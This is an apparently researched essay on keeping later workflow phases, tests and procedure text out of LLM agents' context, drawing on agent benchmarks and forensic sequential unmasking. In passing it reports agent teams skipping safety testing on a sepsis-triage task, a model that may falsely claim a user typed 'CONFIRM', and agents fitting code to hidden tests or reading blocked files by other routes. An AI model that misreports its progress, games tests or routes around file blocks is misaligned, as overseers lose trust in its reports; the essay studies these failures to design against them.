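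Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes software for enforcing formats, objected in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the prompts for the free and formatted answers hadn't been equivalent. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better-matched prompts, and the enforced format scored slightly higher on all three. Kurt's employer has an interest in that conclusion, but the objection is fair. A format with room for reasoning before the answer also removes the most obvious source of harm.

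Part of the disagreement comes from treating two different things as one. A prompt can request a format, which puts information about the last step in the model's context. Software can also enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it. If A is the set of tokens the format allows, enforcement changes the probability of an allowed token t from p(t) to

p(t) / (sum of p over all tokens in A)

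Suppose the model would begin its answer with "The" 70% of the time, "12" 18% of the time and "11" 12% of the time. If the format allows only a number, "12" gets 0.18/0.30 = 60% and the correct "11" gets 40%. Most of the time, the model would have started a sentence and worked the answer out. Enforcement makes it guess. (These probabilities are invented.)

Only requesting a format in the prompt lets the model know what comes later, since a format can be enforced without the prompt mentioning it. To separate the effects of requesting and enforcing a format, a researcher needs runs with no format, runs with only a request, and runs with both a request and enforcement. The difference between the first two sets of runs is the effect of knowing about the format.

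Enforcing a format does less damage when it starts late. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) let models reason freely and enforced the format only on the parts that a program had to read. This improved accuracy by up to 10 points over the methods they compared it with. Models that already reason at length before answering should lose less accuracy for the same reason. For other models, putting the "reason" field first has no downside.

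### Less care because someone else will check

A model that expects tests may concentrate on them too much. Expecting a reviewer could make its work worse in the opposite way, because the model may leave the checking to the reviewer.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents check less when they work in teams. In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between the two. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

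With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice.

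These habits seem to account for most of the difference. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The gap fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The adjustment relies on labels from a model that had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its labels. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse on safety, but the same habits explained less of the difference.

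Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, let that coder change any file, and have the manager write a document of safety requirements. This fits the idea that each agent had been leaving the overall result to someone else.

It doesn't show that expecting a reviewer makes an agent careless. The ordinary teams had no reviewers, and their members saw only part of the job. Some may have done only that part because the manager had asked them to. Adding a reviewer may also make the coder work less carefully while the reviewer catches some of the mistakes, which makes the two effects hard to separate. To isolate the effect of the expectation, a researcher could tell half of a group of agents working alone that a reviewer will follow, then inspect all of the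 work before any review.

If an agent did rely on a later model to catch its mistakes, that model would often miss them. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review matched pairs of correct and incorrect code. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at telling them apart, but it still accepted 77% of the incorrect versions. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the incorrect versions, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own incorrect code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'.

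In the main BOBA experiment, agents worked through 20 requests in a row, and on average the final project passed every hidden test 51% of the time. This rose to 59% when, after each failed request, agents got a message that verification had failed and one chance to repair the work. The message revealed nothing about what the tests contained.

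## Telling the effect of future content from the effect of a longer prompt

Deleting the instructions about the specification, tests and code from the booking prompt hides the later phases from the model, but it also makes the prompt shorter and leaves fewer instructions to follow. Designers who hide later phases often also remove the tools for those phases and have software decide when the model moves on. If the interview then improves, any of these changes could be the reason.

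### Customer support, one step at a time

In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) changed all of these things at once. They built JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated customer-support conversations about online orders, loan applications and telecommunications, and tested two kinds of agent on it. One had all the tools and a single prompt containing the whole procedure, with if-then rules for every branch. The other was given one step at a time. After each tool call, a controller used the result to choose the next step, then replaced the agent's instructions and tools with those for that step.

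Their coverage score is strict about order. If the agent's tool calls differ from the expected sequence, because one is missing, extra or out of place, the conversation scores 0. Otherwise its score is

(correct parameter values) / (expected parameter values)

counted over all the calls, and the coverage score is the average over conversations. Suppose a loan application requires three calls with five values between them, such as an applicant number and a credit score. An agent that makes the three calls in order but gets one value wrong scores 0.8. An agent that skips the risk check and approves the loan scores 0, even if the customer deserved the loan.

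Working one step at a time raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.564 to 0.717 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.437 to 0.649, so the smaller model with a controller beat the larger one without it. These averages don't show where the gain came from, so the table below breaks them down. In each cell, the first score is for the agent given the whole procedure and the second is for the agent given one step at a time.

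| Model | Nothing went wrong | A tool failed | Information was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 |

For the two OpenAI models, the step-by-step version made no difference when everything went smoothly. It helped when a tool returned an error or the customer left something out. The agent should have stopped in those cases, but agents with the whole procedure often continued.

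That fits the idea that seeing later steps leads an agent to carry on, but it fits equally well with the second agent being unable to carry on. An agent without the loan-approval tool can't approve a loan. When a tool fails, the expected sequence leaves out every call that depended on it, so removing the later tools prevents the most obvious way of scoring 0, which is to make those calls anyway.

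Claude 3.5 Haiku's score more than doubled even when nothing went wrong, so stopping in time can't fully explain that model's gain. Perhaps it did better because the prompt was simpler. The controller also removed the instructions for completed steps, so the study hid past instructions as well as future ones. All four models date from 2024.

### Newer comparisons that change fewer things

In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar at the bank BMO, but then compared their full system with variants of it. In the full system, a controller chose each step and the agent saw only the rules for that step. One variant kept the same controller and tools but showed the agent the complete policy at every step. In another, the agent still saw only the current step's rules but chose the next step itself. The figures are the percentages of cases that the agent completed correctly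 in all three runs.

| Task and model | Full system | Complete policy visible | Agent chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support, GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5 | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| Telecom support, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Card disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 |
| Card disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

Requiring three successes out of three makes gaps look bigger than they would in single runs, but these drops are still large. The second column rules out tools and the controller as the cause. The extra procedure text hurt these fairly cheap models.

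Text about the future may not be what hurt them, because the complete policy is also longer and covers finished steps and branches that a given case never reaches. The card-dispute procedure has 26 steps and nine decision points, which makes much of the policy irrelevant to any one customer. The last column doesn't isolate the controller's effect either, because an agent that can pick any step presumably has to see a list of them, including later ones.

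Outside guidance can help an agent a great deal even when nothing is hidden from it. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gave a GPT-5.4 support agent a second model as a checker. Before each reply to the customer, the checker identified which required step the agent hadn't yet done and told the agent to do it. It could also block an unauthorized change to an account, but only once per customer message. The share of telecom tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%.

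Kang and colleagues also tried putting the checker's map of the procedure in the agent's prompt, without the checker. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the map alone raised the success rate only from 25% to 32.5%, compared with 67.5% for the full arrangement. On retail tasks, the map alone lowered the rate from 57.5% to 35%. So much of the gain in JourneyBench could have come just from the controller keeping track of the agent's place in the procedure.

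*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of hiding alone. The researchers turned customer-service procedures into short programs, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed on 819 tasks in seven settings, such as a bank and a hotel, with the same customer-service tools throughout. The model saw either the whole program, the whole program with software that tracked its position and put the current step first, or only the current step with the same tracking.

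| Tasks passed (%) | Whole program | Whole program, current step first | Current step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 819 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 92.9 |
| 277 requests to carry out | 91.7 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| 542 requests to refuse | 86.3 | 91.3 | 93.9 |

Only the last two columns differ purely in what the model could see, and the difference between them is 1.9 points (p = 0.044). No single setting showed this difference convincingly. Pointing out the current step added 2.8 points without hiding anything. If that holds elsewhere, a designer could get more than half of the benefit by telling the model which step it is on.

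The whole gain came from requests that the model should have refused. This resembles the JourneyBench result, but here the model still had the tools to go ahead, so a missing tool can't explain the gain. This is the best evidence so far that seeing the rest of a procedure makes a model more likely to continue when it shouldn't. But the prompt with the rest of the program was also longer, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare it with another prompt of the same length.

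Step-by-step guidance also hurt weaker models in this study. On the bank tasks, GPT-4o-mini fell from 75.2% with the whole program to 48.8% with only the current step, although it had gained 21 points in JourneyBench. One difference is that the JourneyBench controller moved the agent between steps, while here the model had to open and close each step itself. Qwen2.5-7B also did worse with only the current step, and restoring the whole program below that step raised its score only from 54.4% to 55.2%, so the hidden text probably wasn't the reason for its drop.

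In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave bank-compliance agents either the full policy or a tool for looking it up, and found no systematic difference across three models on only five tasks. In the main experiment, agents met all the requirements in 8 of 596 runs, so there was little success for either arrangement to affect.

### Long prompts, many instructions and many tools

Prompt length alone might explain results like the one from BMO, if long prompts hurt performance whatever they contain. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that they do. Performance fell when the researchers padded prompts with blank space, and also when they inserted tokens that the model couldn't attend to.

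In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) argues that masked text and blank space are both misleading as padding. Liu hid a fact such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of ordinary but irrelevant text around the fact, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. Blocking the model's attention to that same text cut accuracy to about half, perhaps because blocking leaves long gaps that never occur in training. On a general-knowledge test, about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

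Competing statements did ruin retrieval. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the surrounding text consisted of similar statements, including some that gave the river a different code. The models were small and the task was a simple lookup, and Liu does not rule out that length could harm reasoning. Still, instructions for later phases look more like competing statements than neutral text, because "ask the user questions" and "write code" both tell the model what to do, and only one is right at the moment.

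Length is also an unlikely explanation for some of the earlier evidence. Yang and colleagues kept the word count fixed while varying how often a premature action appeared, and the prompts in the finance study differed by one sentence.

The number of things a model has to handle may matter more than the length of the prompt. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) studies prompts that ask a model to process many items together. When the number of items stayed the same, adding filler to raise the average item's length from 136 tokens to 326 hardly changed the success rate.

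Models become less likely to follow every instruction in a prompt as the number of instructions grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as including one word and avoiding another. The table shows how often two of the models followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
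| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |

Part of this collapse would happen even if models followed each rule just as reliably in longer lists. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of its essays. But Sonnet 5 followed all 10 rules in 94% of its essays, so at the same reliability per rule it would have followed all 40 in about 0.94⁴ = 78%. It did so in only 24%, even though the longer lists had a smaller share of the harder rules. In a separate test, the same models recalled facts almost perfectly from contexts of up to about 64,000 tokens, so the amount of text in the rule lists was probably not the problem.

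Adding a few instructions can make a model much less likely to follow one it already had. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a limit on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when that was the only instruction, but 20% and 2% of the time when given five more. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) estimates that GPT-4o mini can handle 37 or 38 rules that each replace one word with another while still making 95% of the replacements correctly.

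In all of these experiments, every rule applied to the same answer. An instruction to write tests doesn't apply while the model is asking questions, so it may use less of the model's capacity than a rule about the questions would. Nobody seems to have measured the difference.

Long lists of tools can also cause errors, though the evidence is thinner. In *HumanMCP* (2026), models picked the right tool about 10 percentage points less often with 100 tools than with 10. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that as the list grew, models chose wrong tools, wrote faulty calls or, in up to 19% of cases, called nothing. According to *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), earlier work found that adding similar tools lowers accuracy. However, an agent in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) succeeded 90% of the time with either 42 or 200 tools, but on only 10 tasks.

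In JourneyBench, whether the agent could still reach the tools for later steps seems much more important than how many tools it had. Each kind of business had only 12 to 15 tools, so crowding probably doesn't explain the result.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

The booking tool would be a good subject for the missing test, but the later instructions in its original prompt are only three short sentences, so deleting them barely changes the prompt's length. For the test, the later phases should have detailed instructions like those in a skill, about 2,000 tokens in all.

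Four groups of runs would then use the same model, the same questioning instructions and the same tools, including the one for creating files. Every prompt would give the goal of building a booking tool and ask the model to write "DONE" when it has finished asking. The groups would differ only in what comes after that:

| Group | Text after the questioning instructions |
|---|---|
| Shown | Detailed instructions for the specification, tests and code |
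| Hidden | Nothing |
| Neutral | About 2,000 tokens of instructions that never apply |
| Named | "A specification, tests and code will follow." |

Liu's results are a good reason to use ordinary readable text in the neutral group rather than blank space. If that text gave instructions for situations that won't arise, such as the user switching to French, it would roughly match the future content in number of instructions as well as length.

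The most important comparison is between the shown and neutral groups. If the model rushes more when it can see the real later steps, their content is the cause. If it rushes equally in both groups, and more than in the hidden group, the cause is the longer prompt, and any cut of the same size should help. The named group shows whether leaving out the details is enough. If a single sentence about what follows causes as much rushing as the full instructions, progressive disclosure won't solve the problem, because it leaves that sentence in.

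A simulated user could hold fixed answers to 12 decisions about the tool, such as how long a booking can last, and reveal an answer only when the model asks. Software can then count the decisions left open when the model writes "DONE". This count is a better main measure than the number of questions, because ten poor questions might settle fewer decisions than one good one. The software could also record whether the model created any files before it finished asking. Someone should read a sample of the conversations, because Balaji and colleagues found that their simulated customers sometimes invented information or ended the conversation early.

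Suppose a run counts as rushed if more than three decisions are still open, a cutoff that the researchers should choose before they see any results. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of rushing in two groups, the number of runs needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. For rates of 20% and 10%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, so about 200 runs per group, or 800 in total. Smaller effects require many more runs. Telling 20% from 15% takes about 900 per group, and the effect Yu and colleagues found was smaller still. Using the same projects and simulated users in every group would help, because each run then has a direct counterpart in the other groups.

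The runs should also cover many projects. Two hundred interviews about one booking tool would be weak evidence about other projects, however small the p-value. In Yu and colleagues' bank tasks, for example, the gain from showing only the current step instead of the whole program had a p-value of 0.021 when they treated every task as independent, but 0.19 when they grouped the tasks that shared a goal.

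## How designers keep later phases out of view

Content about a later phase is hidden only if it is absent from the model's context and the model has no way to fetch it. An unopened test file in the project folder is not hidden, because an agent can open it at any time. Removing a tool does not by itself hide a later phase either. An agent that can't create files can't write code too early, but it may still have read that coding comes next, and this may affect the questions it asks.

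The table lists seven common methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the model can still read | Who decides to move on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to wait | Everything | The model | The model starts anyway |
| Plan mode | That a plan and then code will follow | The user, by approving the plan | The model hurries to the plan |
| Later instructions in a separate file | The reference to the file, and the file itself once opened | The model | The model opens the file too early or not at all |
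| Skills that only the user can start | Any mention of later skills elsewhere in the context | The user | The user forgets the next skill or starts it too soon |
| Fresh session or subagent | The hand-off, standing instructions and any files within reach | The user, a parent agent or a script | The hand-off or a stray file reveals the rest |
| Controller that swaps prompt and tools | The current step and usually the conversation so far | Software, using conditions set in advance | A condition accepts the model's word that it has finished |
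| Files the agent can't read | Everything else in its context | Someone else, since blocking a file doesn't end a phase | The agent finds a copy or another way to read the file |

The order is only rough because the methods restrict access to different things. A controller can block later tools while keeping the whole conversation, whereas a fresh session drops the conversation but may leave every file readable. Designers often combine the methods.

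### Instructions to wait, and plan mode

An instruction such as "do not write the specification yet" does not hide the later phase from the model. Pocock warns in his *writing-for-agents skill* that a prohibition makes the forbidden behavior more available to the model. He advises writers to describe the behavior they want and to use prohibitions only for hard limits that can't be worded positively. In Rana's experiment with forbidden words, though, the ban usually helped.

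Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, read the implementation and found that plan mode consisted mostly of extra prompt text, although it looks like a stronger measure because the user switches the software into a different state. When the mode began, the software told the model that the user did not want it to "execute yet", and it kept adding reminders that the agent was in read-only mode. It also listed four phases: understand the request, design an approach, review it against the user's intentions, and write the final plan.

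The tools for editing files stayed available. The agent apparently used one to write the plan, an ordinary text file in a dedicated folder. Ronacher found nothing except the prompt to prevent the agent from editing other files.

This version of plan mode added later phases to the context. While the model was still trying to understand the request, it had already read that it would have to write a plan "detailed enough to execute effectively". The word "yet" also implied that execution would follow. According to its description, the tool for leaving plan mode was for tasks that require writing code, and calling it signaled the end of planning. This fits Pocock's complaint that agents rush in plan mode, but Ronacher didn't test for rushing. In limited trials, he saw little difference between how the agent used its tools in plan mode and outside it.

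Current tools enforce more of the limits on what an agent can do while planning. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now blocks edits until the user approves the plan, unless the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks in that session. Shell commands can still run during planning, usually after a second model has reviewed them. According to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, the coding assistant Continue removes the tools for editing files and running commands but keeps all tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Some of those tools may be able to change things. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that also needs approval before it edits and can enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous.

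These controls make it harder for the model to write code too early. They don't hide the fact that it is planning code, so they have no obvious effect on how many questions it asks first.

Claude Code can also discard the planning conversation once the user approves the plan. In an April 2026 version of the documentation, every option for approving a plan also offered to do this, but users now have to turn on a setting to see the offer. Clearing the conversation keeps abandoned ideas out of the coding phase, but it can't affect the planning phase, which is already over.

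### Instructions that load later

A designer can move the instructions for a later phase to another file and leave a reference to that file. Pocock calls this a context pointer. It names the material and specifies when the agent should fetch it. He says the pointer's wording determines how reliably the agent fetches the file at the right moment.

IBM gives an example in the documentation for its agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate. A user asks whether a product called Gadget Max is running low. The agent has one skill for checking inventory and another for placing orders. It compares the question with the descriptions of both skills and loads only the inventory skill. A script then calculates that the stock will last 0.6 days and returns the status "critical". The agent opens a guide explaining what this status requires only after it receives the status. Following the guide, it runs a second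 script that calculates how much to reorder.

The agent in this example learns the procedure in pieces. It never sees the tools for placing orders, and IBM stresses that it can't call them. But it has read the description of the ordering skill, because it needed it to choose between the two skills. A description of the booking tool such as "writes a specification from the user's answers" would reveal most of what the designer meant to hide.

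Skills that only the user can start avoid this leak. A setting removes the skill's description from the agent's context, and the agent can't load the skill until the user types its name. The user decides when the interview is over, which helps if the agent tends to stop early. However, the user has to remember the skills. When there are too many to remember, Pocock suggests a "router" skill that lists the others and explains when to use each. But running the router during the interview would put the later phases back in the context.

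### Why a call within the conversation hides nothing

Suppose the designer of the booking tool writes this skill:

```
1. Run the ask-questions skill.
2. Write a specification from the answers.
3. Write tests for the specification.
4. Write code that passes the tests.
```

The questioning instructions are now in their own file, but the model reads that file in the same conversation. Loading it removes nothing from the context, so steps 2 to 4 are still there while the model asks its questions, just as they would be if everything were in one file.

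This is the reason for Pocock's rule that hiding later steps works only across a real context boundary, such as a hand-off to a new session or a subagent. If the agent starts a subagent with only the questioning instructions, steps 2 to 4 stay in the parent's context, and the subagent doesn't receive them unless the parent passes them on.

The rule is slightly too strict if read literally. A boundary is necessary only once the model has read about the later steps, because text that hasn't been loaded can't affect its work. If the user starts Pocock's questioning skill in a new conversation and types the name of the document-writing skill only after the interview, the model conducts that interview without the later instructions. But those instructions stay in the context if the user goes on to discuss a second feature, so the second interview would need a new conversation to exclude them.

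The rule follows from what a context is, so it doesn't need experimental support. It doesn't settle whether hiding the steps improves the work.

### A fresh session for each phase

HumanLayer, which makes software for working with coding agents, has built a workflow around this kind of boundary. ZenML's *Evolution from RPI to CRISPY* (2026) summarizes a talk in which HumanLayer's Dex Horthy explained why the company abandoned an earlier version. The old planning prompt contained 85 instructions and was supposed to make the model discuss design options with the user before writing a plan. About half the time or more, the model went straight to the complete plan.

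The new workflow has seven stages. In the first, the agent reads the ticket describing the requested change and writes questions about how the existing code works. In the second, an agent with a fresh context answers those questions without being told what the team intends to build.

Hiding the goal is meant to produce facts about the code that nobody has selected to suit a particular design. HumanLayer's *How workflow phases fit together* adds that reviewers can then correct a wrong fact before it becomes a design assumption. The company hasn't published a test of this stage on its own. The new version of the workflow also cut each prompt to fewer than 40 instructions and added documents for people to review, so those changes may explain any improvement. The summary describes productivity gains of two to three times as a result in one place and as a target in another.

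HumanLayer's boundary is also incomplete. According to its *Skills and workflows reference*, the research agent reads one file of questions and skips the ticket unless the user names it. But unless something else blocks access, the agent could still find out what the team wants to build by searching the task's files.

HumanLayer can automatically start the research session once the questions exist, and the design discussion session once the research is done. After the design discussion, it waits for the user to start the next session, because a person is supposed to settle the design choices.

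A subagent provides the same separation within a single job. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer, Horthy argues that subagents are most useful for controlling context, not for filling job titles. The parent agent assigns a limited investigation and gets back a short finding. But the parent has the whole task in its context when it writes the subagent's instructions, so it can pass on more than the designer intended, a weakness this method shares with factored decomposition.

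### Software that decides the next step

In some designs, a controller rather than the model decides when to move to the next phase. JourneyBench tested one that replaced the agent's instructions and tools after each tool call. Vectara's *Steps* describes a similar feature in a commercial agent platform, where each step has its own instructions and list of tools. When the model finishes its turn, the software checks a list of conditions and moves to the first step whose condition is true. The model can't call a later step's tools until the software moves to that step.

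The full conversation carries over from one step to the next. This is harmless the first time through, since the conversation can't contain phases that haven't happened. But a designer can make the agent restart at an early step with every new user message. A model that returns to the questioning step this way still has the previous round's specification and code in its context. Vectara recommends subagents when a phase needs a fresh start, and it considers steps unnecessary for most agents.

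A controller's reliability depends on its conditions. Vectara warns that if a step is supposed to end when the user types "CONFIRM", the model may report that the user typed it when they didn't. A condition that reads a tool's result is safer, because the model can't invent the return value of a tool it actually called. However, the software uses the most recent result from the whole session, so an old approval could satisfy the condition again.

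The design can also fail if a step has no condition for moving on. The planning step in Vectara's own example of planning before acting has none, so the software would go to the execution step after the model's first complete turn, even if the model had asked the user a question instead of writing a plan.

For the booking tool, the condition could be that every open decision on the list has an answer. The model then couldn't leave the questioning step just by reporting that it had finished.

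A looser kind of controller leaves the order of the steps to the model and intervenes only when something goes wrong. Strands Agents' *Steering*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes separate software that checks each tool call before it runs. The software can let the call proceed, pause it for human input, or cancel it and give the agent advice. If the booking agent tried to create a file while decisions were still open, the software could cancel the call and tell the agent to ask about them, so the agent wouldn't need to read that rule in advance.

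The advice has to suit the phase. One example in the documentation is an instruction for an agent to wrap up after more than five tool calls. In an interview, that instruction would make the agent rush, which is what the designer wanted to prevent.

### Files out of reach

Test cases, rubrics and expected answers often exist as files, so a designer who hides the instructions for later phases may still leave these files readable. In Claude Code, a deny rule can block a tool in every mode, even the one that skips permission checks. Another setting requires user approval before Claude Code runs recognized commands that read files outside the project folder.

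A rule that blocks only the recognized ways of reading a file leaves others open, such as writing a short program that opens it. Anthropic distinguishes permissions, which govern whether an action may start, from sandboxes and other isolation, which limit what the action can reach once it runs. Hiding a test file from an agent that keeps trying to read it requires isolation, and the simplest form is to keep the file on another machine.

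Blocks can also have gaps that their designers didn't expect. The notes for a research skill on SkillsMP, a site that collects skills, describe two. The skill checks each tool call before it runs, but doesn't check calls made by subagents it starts. It also keeps working files in a temporary folder that other skills in the same session can read.

Old versions and logs need the same care. SWE-Bench Pro's project histories, for example, still contained the official fixes. The designer also has to stop the agent from running the hidden tests, because an agent that can run the tests can fit its work to them without reading them.

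### What to hand over

A context boundary removes useful material along with the material a designer wants to hide, so the hand-off has to put the useful part back. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe how they do this at Infobip, in four phases:

1. In research, the agent can read and search but not edit. The practitioner guides its direction but withholds opinions, to avoid anchoring it. The product is a document of checked findings.
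2. In planning, the practitioner and agent discuss the approach, starting from that document. The practitioner then reduces the discussion to the decisions they have validated, and this file replaces the conversation.
3. In task definition, they divide the work into pieces small enough for one session. Each task has an identifier, a goal, its dependencies, the relevant code, acceptance criteria and a method of checking the result.
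4. In implementation, a fresh session receives one task and the project's standing instructions. It does the work, checks it, records what happened and ends.

The paper's main reason for using fresh sessions is that a false statement from the research phase can persist through a long conversation, and abandoned ideas can distract the model. Separate sessions also keep the implementation instructions out of the research phase, but the paper doesn't present this as their purpose. It comes closest in its rule about withholding opinions, which hides the desired result from the agent that gathers the evidence.

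Kapetanovic and colleagues report no measurements of their own, but they suggest some that teams could make, such as the share of tasks that succeed in one session and how often people have to correct the instructions. Their workflow is a useful description of how to build a hand-off, but only weak evidence that this hand-off works better than a long conversation.

For the booking tool, the specification phase needs the user's decisions, preferably in the user's own words, along with any limits the user mentioned and anything still unsettled. It doesn't need the order of the questions or the ideas the user rejected, except that an idea likely to come back should get one line explaining why it was rejected. In coding work, a hand-off can also point to files and line numbers, so the next agent can check the source without receiving everything the previous one read.

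Hand-off instructions can reveal the next phase before it begins. If the questioning instructions end with a template headed "Input for the test writer", the model will have read that heading before it asks its first question. HumanLayer's skills finish with a message that names the next command, which the model presumably knows from instructions it has had since the start. A designer can avoid this by supplying the template only when the phase is over, or by having the controlling software choose the next command.

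Even more simply, designers can use the phase's own product as the hand-off. For example, the completed list of open decisions can go straight to the specification phase, so the questioning model doesn't need to know who will read it.

The content of an earlier phase can also reveal what comes later. HumanLayer's reference includes a sample request to remove a "proposed-solution question" from a set of research questions. Even a neutral-sounding question such as "How does the office calendar handle two events at the same time?" lets the researcher infer that someone is thinking of building on the calendar. "How does the office record who is using a room?" doesn't favor any design. File names such as "tests" or "05-structure-outline" can reveal just as much if an agent returns to an earlier phase and lists the folder.

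The opposite failure occurs when a later session is supposed to reuse earlier findings but never receives them. AI Hero's page on its research skill warns that past research files don't load automatically, so a person or another skill has to point the new session to them.

### The booking tool in four sessions

The original booking prompt put all four phases in one context, so the model would also have still had the tests in its context when it wrote the code in the last phase. A designer who wants to hide the tests from that phase has to hide something an earlier phase produced.

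In the design below, each phase has a fresh session.

| Phase | What the model receives | What is withheld | Completion criterion | Hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The goal, the questioning instructions and access to the user | Instructions for the other phases, and tools for editing project files | Every open decision has the user's answer next to it, and the user has checked the list for gaps | The list of decisions and answers |
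| Specification | The goal, the list and the instructions for specifications | The interview transcript, and instructions for tests and code | Every answer appears as a numbered requirement, every requirement comes from an answer, and the user approves the document | The specification, including function names and conventions |
| Tests | The specification and the instructions for tests | The instructions for writing code, and any earlier version of the program | Every requirement has at least one test, and the tests fail on an empty program | The test file, which goes to the checking software only |
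| Code | The specification and the instructions for code | The test cases, and the ability to run them | The program runs, and the agent has demonstrated each requirement with a check of its own | The program, which goes to the checking software |

A short script could run this arrangement:

```python
answers = run("questions.md", goal)
spec    = run("specification.md", goal, answers)
tests   = run("tests.md", spec)
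code    = run("code.md", spec)
report  = check(code, tests)
```

Each call to `run` starts a new session that receives only the items in its brackets. The script contains the full order of the phases, but no session can read it. The instruction files also have to stay outside the project folder, because the questioning model could infer much of the plan from seeing tests.md and code.md there.

Several choices in the table are compromises. The questioning model still knows the goal, and the function names in the specification make it obvious that code will follow. The test writer doesn't get the user's original answers, so the tests will miss anything the specification left out. The user has to catch those gaps when approving the specification.

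The coding instruction also has to change from "write code that passes the tests" to "write code that meets the specification", because the model can't see any tests. If the program fails, the software can return the number of the failed requirement without the input that caused the failure. Too many rounds of this feedback would let the model fit its code to the tests by trial and error, so the designer should limit them.

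A user can do the same without a script by opening four conversations and copying the hand-off from each one to the next. The user then has to keep the test file out of the folder where the coding agent works.

### The same problem in forensic science

Forensic scientists had this problem long before language models. A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, left by an unknown person, with an exemplar, taken from a known person. Latent prints are often smudged, so the examiner has to judge which marks are real features. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's print may interpret unclear marks in the latent print as features of the suspect's.

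After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI wrongly matched a latent print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) recount in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison* that the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked in the latent print so that they fitted Mayfield's print better. The examiners also began to find features that weren't there.

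Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure meant to prevent such circular reasoning. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) proposed it for forensic work in general in *Context Management Toolbox*. The examiner studies the evidence and records its features before seeing anything from the suspect. The procedure limits the changes the examiner may make after seeing the suspect's sample, and the examiner documents each one, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that orders all the relevant information, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

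Someone still has to know the whole case. *Sequential Unmasking*, an earlier proposal for DNA laboratories, gives this role to a case manager, who decides what to test and how, and keeps irrelevant information from the analyst who interprets the results. In the booking design, the script fills this role.

Ulery and colleagues had 170 examiners each study 22 pairs of prints, using software that showed the latent first and recorded any later changes to the features they marked. In 90.3% of the cases where examiners concluded that two prints came from the same person, they had added or deleted features after seeing the exemplar. In the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the exemplar.

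The high rate doesn't mean that 90% of the matches were biased, because examiners spend more time on a latent once they see a possible match, and a second look can reveal real features. No group saw the exemplar first, so the study can't show that the fixed order prevents errors. It shows that people often revise an early reading once they see what it will be compared with, and that a saved record makes the revisions visible.

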